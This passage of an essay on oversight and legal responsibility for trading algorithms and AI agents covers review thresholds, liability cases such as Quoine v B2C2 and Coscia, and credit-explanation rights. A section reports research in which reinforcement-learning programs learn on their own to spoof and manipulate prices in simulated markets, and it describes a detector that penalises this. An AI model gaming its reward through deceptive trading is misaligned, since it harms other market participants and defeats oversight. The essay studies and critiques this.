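If p is one in 1,000, c is 50% and L is $20 for a child order of 200 shares, a review saves one cent on average. Thirty seconds of a reviewer's time costs $1 at $120 an hour, so the review isn't worth doing. For the parent order, the main danger is an extra zero, which might cost $30,000. With the same p and a c of 80%, a review saves $24 on average, and three minutes of work costs $6. Waiting three minutes hardly matters for a sale that takes all afternoon. These figures are invented, but the gap between the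 two results would survive large changes in them.

The agent's actions could then be divided like this:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Choose the time and size of the next child order, within the limits | Runs freely |
| Choose among trading venues that the firm has approved | Runs freely |
| Cancel its own waiting orders or sell more slowly | Runs freely |
| Continue after the price has fallen 3% since the sale began | Pauses for the dealer |
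| Continue when price feeds disagree or a takeover bid is announced | Pauses for the dealer |
| Extend the sale into the next day | Needs the portfolio manager's signature |
| Sell more than 60,000 shares, or a different share | Needs the portfolio manager's signature |
| Raise a limit or switch off an alert | Needs a signature from risk staff, who make the change themselves |

Separate software has to enforce the pauses, as with any hard limit. The agent can sell more slowly without asking, but the dealer should see how far behind schedule it is.

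The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds to a pause. This fund can leave the order paused, since nothing forces it to sell today. If it needed the cash by evening, the dealer could arrange beforehand for a simple program to take over after ten minutes and sell the rest in equal slices. A market-making agent needs different rules because pausing it withdraws its quotes. In May 2010, many firms' automatic stops withdrew their quotes at the same time.

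Finally, the firm can measure c instead of guessing it. Once or twice a month, it could plant a fault, such as a parent order with an extra zero, and record whether the reviewer stops it. The system would never send the planted order to the market. If reviewers approve four out of ten planted faults, c is about 60% for faults of that kind, and the firm may need to send reviewers fewer requests or set a tighter hard limit on approved orders.

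## Who answers for an algorithm's decision?

A signature on an order shows who approved it, but not who is responsible if it goes wrong. People may want to know who pays for the loss, who gets punished and who owes an explanation, and the answers can differ. A trader who loses money to a faulty program mainly wants the money back. A regulator may want to fine the firm even if nobody else lost anything. Someone refused a bank loan may have no loss to claim or offence to report, but may still want to know why.

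Nobody can sue or prosecute a program. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI and retail finance for the FCA's board, notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality. Courts and regulators therefore have to trace a decision back to a firm or a person. This is easier when deciding who pays, because a firm can owe money whatever its staff intended, while the harshest punishments usually depend on what somebody knew or wanted.

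### Firms and their managers

As a basic rule, a trading firm answers for its algorithms, including those it bought. Under the EU's RTS 6 standard, a firm that buys or outsources its software remains fully responsible for complying. The firm can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but software contracts often cap such claims. If a firm pays $200,000 a year for a program, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and a fault costs $5 million, the firm bears at least $4.8 million.

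Holding a firm responsible for its algorithm's decisions places the cost on the party that can do most to prevent the harm. The firm chooses the program, sets its limits and can switch it off, while the trader on the other side sees only an order.

Fines on a firm fall largely on its shareholders, as they did at Knight and Citigroup, and a profitable firm might treat them as a cost of doing business. Britain's Senior Managers Regime therefore also gives duties to individual managers. Each senior manager has a formal statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in that area. If a program broke a rule, the regulator would look at what the manager did beforehand, such as asking for tests or acting on warnings, because the breach alone doesn't make the manager liable.

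In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers lost access to them. Another company in the same group supplied the system, but the regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised that company properly. The case shows that a manager can be personally liable over a system that somebody else built, although it did not involve a trading algorithm.

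### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Even when the responsible firm is clear, people may disagree about whether a mistaken trade should stand. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, considered this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute between two cryptocurrency firms.

Quoine ran an exchange and also did about 98% of the market-making on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. The trouble developed in five steps:

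1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its quoting program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new orders to trade ether for Bitcoin.
2. Over the next six days, the old orders ran out and the order book became nearly empty.
3. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. Its software checked whether they could repay by working out what the ether would cost at the prices in the order book. With so few orders left, the software concluded that they might not be able to, and it began buying ether for them at any price.
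4. B2C2, a market maker, had given its own software a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per ether, for times when the order book held too few orders to calculate one. The going rate was about 0.04.
5. The two firms' programs made 13 trades, all at 10 Bitcoin or a tiny fraction less.

B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for ether worth about 12 Bitcoin. The customers who bought it didn't have that much, so their balances became negative. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although filled orders were "irreversible" under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

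Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and ought to have known about the mistake. But no one at either firm knew about these trades when they happened.

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal resolved this by examining the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. Its behaviour therefore reflected choices that Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had made when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the code until the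 trades took place, because otherwise a programmer who discovered a mistake later could leave the program running and profit from it.

The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software working and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had started with a much higher price and cut it to 50 Bitcoin, then to 10. The choice was opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because both programs had agreed on prices exactly as designed and the customers were wrong only about how reliably the exchange would work. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, and a later hearing would decide the damages.

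Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and proposed asking what any trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. The morning after the trades, B2C2 itself emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown.

The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand, but Mance's is easier to extend to programs that learn. If a language model had chosen the 10 Bitcoin price, the relevant knowledge might belong to the company that trained the model, the firm that wrote its instructions or the dealer who started it that morning. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the question of whose knowledge counts, which the ruling left open because B2C2's software was deterministic. Under Mance's test, this question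 would matter less because a court would look mainly at the trades and the circumstances.

### Who bears the cost of a cancellation?

Exchanges can avoid much of the argument about responsibility by publishing a rule in advance. US stock exchanges cancel "clearly erroneous" trades based on how far the price was from a reference price, regardless of what anyone knew. A trader normally has to ask for a review within 30 minutes. Exchanges now generally let a trade stand if it took place within the share's moving price bands.

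Rules for cancelling trades can leave most of a loss with the firm that caused it. After Knight's failure in 2012, trades were cancelled in only six of the 154 affected companies, those whose share prices had moved by at least 30%.

Cancelling a trade moves a loss to somebody else. Suppose a faulty program sells 1,000 shares, normally worth $40 each, at $10. The buyer resells them at $30. The exchange then cancels the first trade, because $10 was 75% below the normal price, but lets the second stand. The buyer gets $10,000 back but still owes 1,000 shares, and has to buy them for $40,000 after receiving $30,000 from the resale. The buyer loses $10,000, while the owner of the faulty program loses nothing.

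Buyers who expect their trades to be cancelled will stay away from a falling market, as some did in May 2010. But letting every trade stand is harsh on a small investor whose stop-loss order sells at one cent.

A third option is to keep the trade but adjust its price, as CME's rules allow in futures markets. If the exchange changed the price of the first trade from $10 to $28, the buyer would make $2,000 compared with the normal price, and the seller's loss would fall from $30,000 to $12,000. This would still give the buyer a reason to step in and the seller a reason to fix the program.

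### Proving what a trader intended

A cancellation rule can apply regardless of intent, but a criminal court usually has to consider it. Navinder Sarao admitted spoofing, which under US law depends on the trader's purpose when placing an order. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that a legitimate trader cancels an order because of something that happens after placing it, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade.

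Michael Coscia, a US futures trader, was convicted of spoofing and commodities fraud for what his programs did over about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one cycle in copper futures. His program offered five contracts slightly above the market price, then posted large bids at rising prices to make demand seem strong. Once the five contracts had sold, it cancelled the bids and posted offers for 184 contracts to push the price down while it bought five back. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

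Prosecutors could show Coscia's purpose in three ways. The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". The code cancelled the large orders if they began to trade. The results also fitted this design, since on one exchange Coscia traded on 0.5% of his large orders but about 52% of his small ones. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the conviction. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, the same court ruled in August 2025 that spoofing counts as fraud, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders.

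### When a program finds the trick itself

If a program learns to spoof without being told to, there may be no designer to testify and no line of code that shows the plan. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) demonstrated such learning in a simulated market. The market had about 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the balance of waiting orders. Byrd added a reinforcement learning program that could buy, sell, post a bid slightly below the market, refresh it, cancel it or do nothing. Its reward was its profit after small transaction costs. It learned to buy shares, post bids that led the fast traders to push the price up, sell at the higher price and cancel the bids.

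The CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading from its definition of spoofing. Byrd concludes that a program that spoofs by accident might not break the current US rule.

A program can also manipulate prices using only orders that get filled. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) uses a model in which a large order moves the price only a little more than a small one. As an extreme case, suppose every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A program that buys 100 shares ten times, starting at $10.00, pays an average of $10.045 per share and pushes the price up to $10.10. It then sells all 1,000 shares in one order. If they sell for close to $10.10 each, the program makes up to $55, although nothing about the company has changed.

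Tsaknaki and colleagues found that a learning program could discover such strategies from limited data when prices were moderately volatile. The program did better than a conventional method that used the correct market model but had to estimate the model's parameters. When prices were very volatile, neither method found a profitable strategy. Like the research on learned collusion, both studies used simulated markets.

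A prosecutor who found such a pattern in real trading data could prove what the program did, but would still have to show that a person intended it. The case would be much stronger if staff had noticed the pattern and left the program running. Programs that learn to keep profits high together raise a similar problem, because competition law usually requires an agreement.

### Negligence, strict liability or a duty to test

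Regulators can avoid having to prove intent by judging orders by their effects. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, they can treat an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. This approach doesn't settle how much care a firm must take or who pays when that care isn't enough.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for the harm its program causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm to other traders, and a $200,000 test would cut that chance to 1%. The test prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If the firm runs the test, the remaining $100,000 of expected harm falls on the other traders under a negligence rule and on the firm under strict liability.

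The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which programs firms run. If this program is expected to earn $250,000 before the cost of the test, a firm liable only for negligence gains $50,000 by running it. But including the remaining harm to other traders, the total is a loss of $50,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm, so it would not run the program.

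Strict liability works only if somebody can trace the harm and is willing to bring a claim. At Coscia's trial, a witness from Citadel said the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with him, and few firms would sue over that.

A regulator can enforce a duty to test before any harm occurs, and without anybody suing. But firms may run tests that reveal little. For example, a program that learned to fool fast traders will look harmless in a simulation without fast traders.

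Byrd offers one tool that such a duty could include. He trained a detector to estimate, from a program's last 20 actions, how much its behaviour resembled spoofing, and then reduced the program's reward for a profitable trade accordingly:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

If a trade makes $100 and the detector scores it 0.9, the program learns as if it had made $10. In the simulation, the program stayed profitable without spoofing, although spoofing would have earned more. But the detector had learned from spoofing that Byrd wrote himself, so it might miss a trick that nobody has thought of.

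The three approaches can work together. Strict liability works best for deciding who pays. Negligence and failure to test are fair grounds for fining a firm or a manager. It seems right to reserve prison for people who meant to deceive or knowingly let a program mislead others.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if that person could predict and control it. People can blame the maker of a conventional program for a design fault, or the user for misusing it. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so its maker and user may both be unable to predict what it does. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and there is no point in blaming the machine.

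A common reply is that people are responsible for choosing to deploy the machine. Somebody who releases a program knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is taking a risk with other people's money. Many legal systems similarly hold the owner of a dangerous animal responsible, even if the owner couldn't foresee whom it would bite. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is.

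This reply is convincing about who should pay, but less so about who is to blame. If a dealer tests a program carefully and it later learns to spoof, the dealer took a risk but did not try to deceive anyone, so a conviction for spoofing would be unjust. Each party may also bear very little responsibility when a model's developer, a software supplier, a bank and a dealer each made one reasonable decision. A rule that the bank pays still compensates the victims, but it doesn't make anyone guilty.

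A bank could compensate everyone its model harmed and still be unable to explain why the model acted as it did.

### When a lender owes reasons

Traders rarely owe each other an explanation. If a market maker's program lowers its bid, a pension fund can sell to someone else. Software can decide a loan application just as quickly and by as strict a rule, but the applicant may need the loan to buy a home and have few other lenders.

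The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A lender can make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the customer has explicitly agreed. The customer can then ask for a person to review the decision, and can contest it.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused an applicant a loan, and SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the data behind the score, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

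In February 2025, the court ruled on how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

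Under US law, a lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule makes no exception for complicated models, but it gives no general right to a human review.

A lender's reasons for refusing credit can be true and still mislead when a model combines factors. Suppose an applicant scores 580 and needs 620. Having less debt or no missed payments would each add 25 points alone, but both together would add 60. The lender can truthfully list debt and missed payments as the main reasons, but an applicant who fixes only one will still be refused.

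The EU's AI Act also treats credit and trading differently. It classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the AI is used to detect fraud. Trading AI is not classed as high-risk. High-risk systems will need risk management, suitable data, activity logs and human oversight. An amendment postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the data protection rights already apply.

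The Act's list is meant to protect people's health, safety and basic rights, which is why it includes credit scores but not market-making programs. An AI agent that invests a family's savings isn't on the list either, although one bad decision could hurt the family as much as a refused loan.

### Agents that act for customers

Mills considered such agents in his report, which the FCA published in July 2026. He found that the Senior Managers Regime works well when AI only assists or advises people. It is harder to apply when AI prepares actions for a person to approve, and hardest when AI acts continuously and a person only monitors the results. The manager is still accountable then, but may struggle to show that anybody had meaningful control.

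Mills wants the FCA to clarify what counts as reasonable steps when systems act with more autonomy. He doesn't propose replacing the regime, and no firm asked him to. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the regulator should publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* noted that wholesale markets were outside the scope of Mills's report, so its direct relevance to trading firms is limited.

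For customers' own agents, Mills recommends a common framework that would link each agent to an identified customer and give it a mandate that others can check. The mandate would state what the agent may do, its limits and how the customer can revoke it. This would help to settle who pays. If a customer lets an agent move up to £500 a month and it moves £5,000, the records would show whether the agent exceeded its mandate and whether the bank could have known. The records wouldn't help a customer whose agent made a foolish choice within the limit. About 26% of people in the report's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised that the usual formal routes to compensation wouldn't apply.

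US brokers have moved faster than the rules. Several major platforms began offering trading agents within about four months in 2026, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. The letter that House Democrats sent to the SEC in June, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), points out that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision or auditing of customers' agents. The legislators asked:

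- whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own legal duties;
- what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for customers;
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser;
- whether agents, or the people who control them, must act in the customer's best interest;
- whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

Suppose an investor tells an agent to keep $20,000 safe, and it buys a risky fund that loses $8,000. If a broker's employee had recommended the fund, the investor could argue that the broker broke its duty to act in the customer's best interest. But if the agent came from an outside developer, the broker can reply that it only carried out an order, and the developer can reply that it isn't a broker. The investor may then have to bear the loss.

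The legislators asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai reported that it could find no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).
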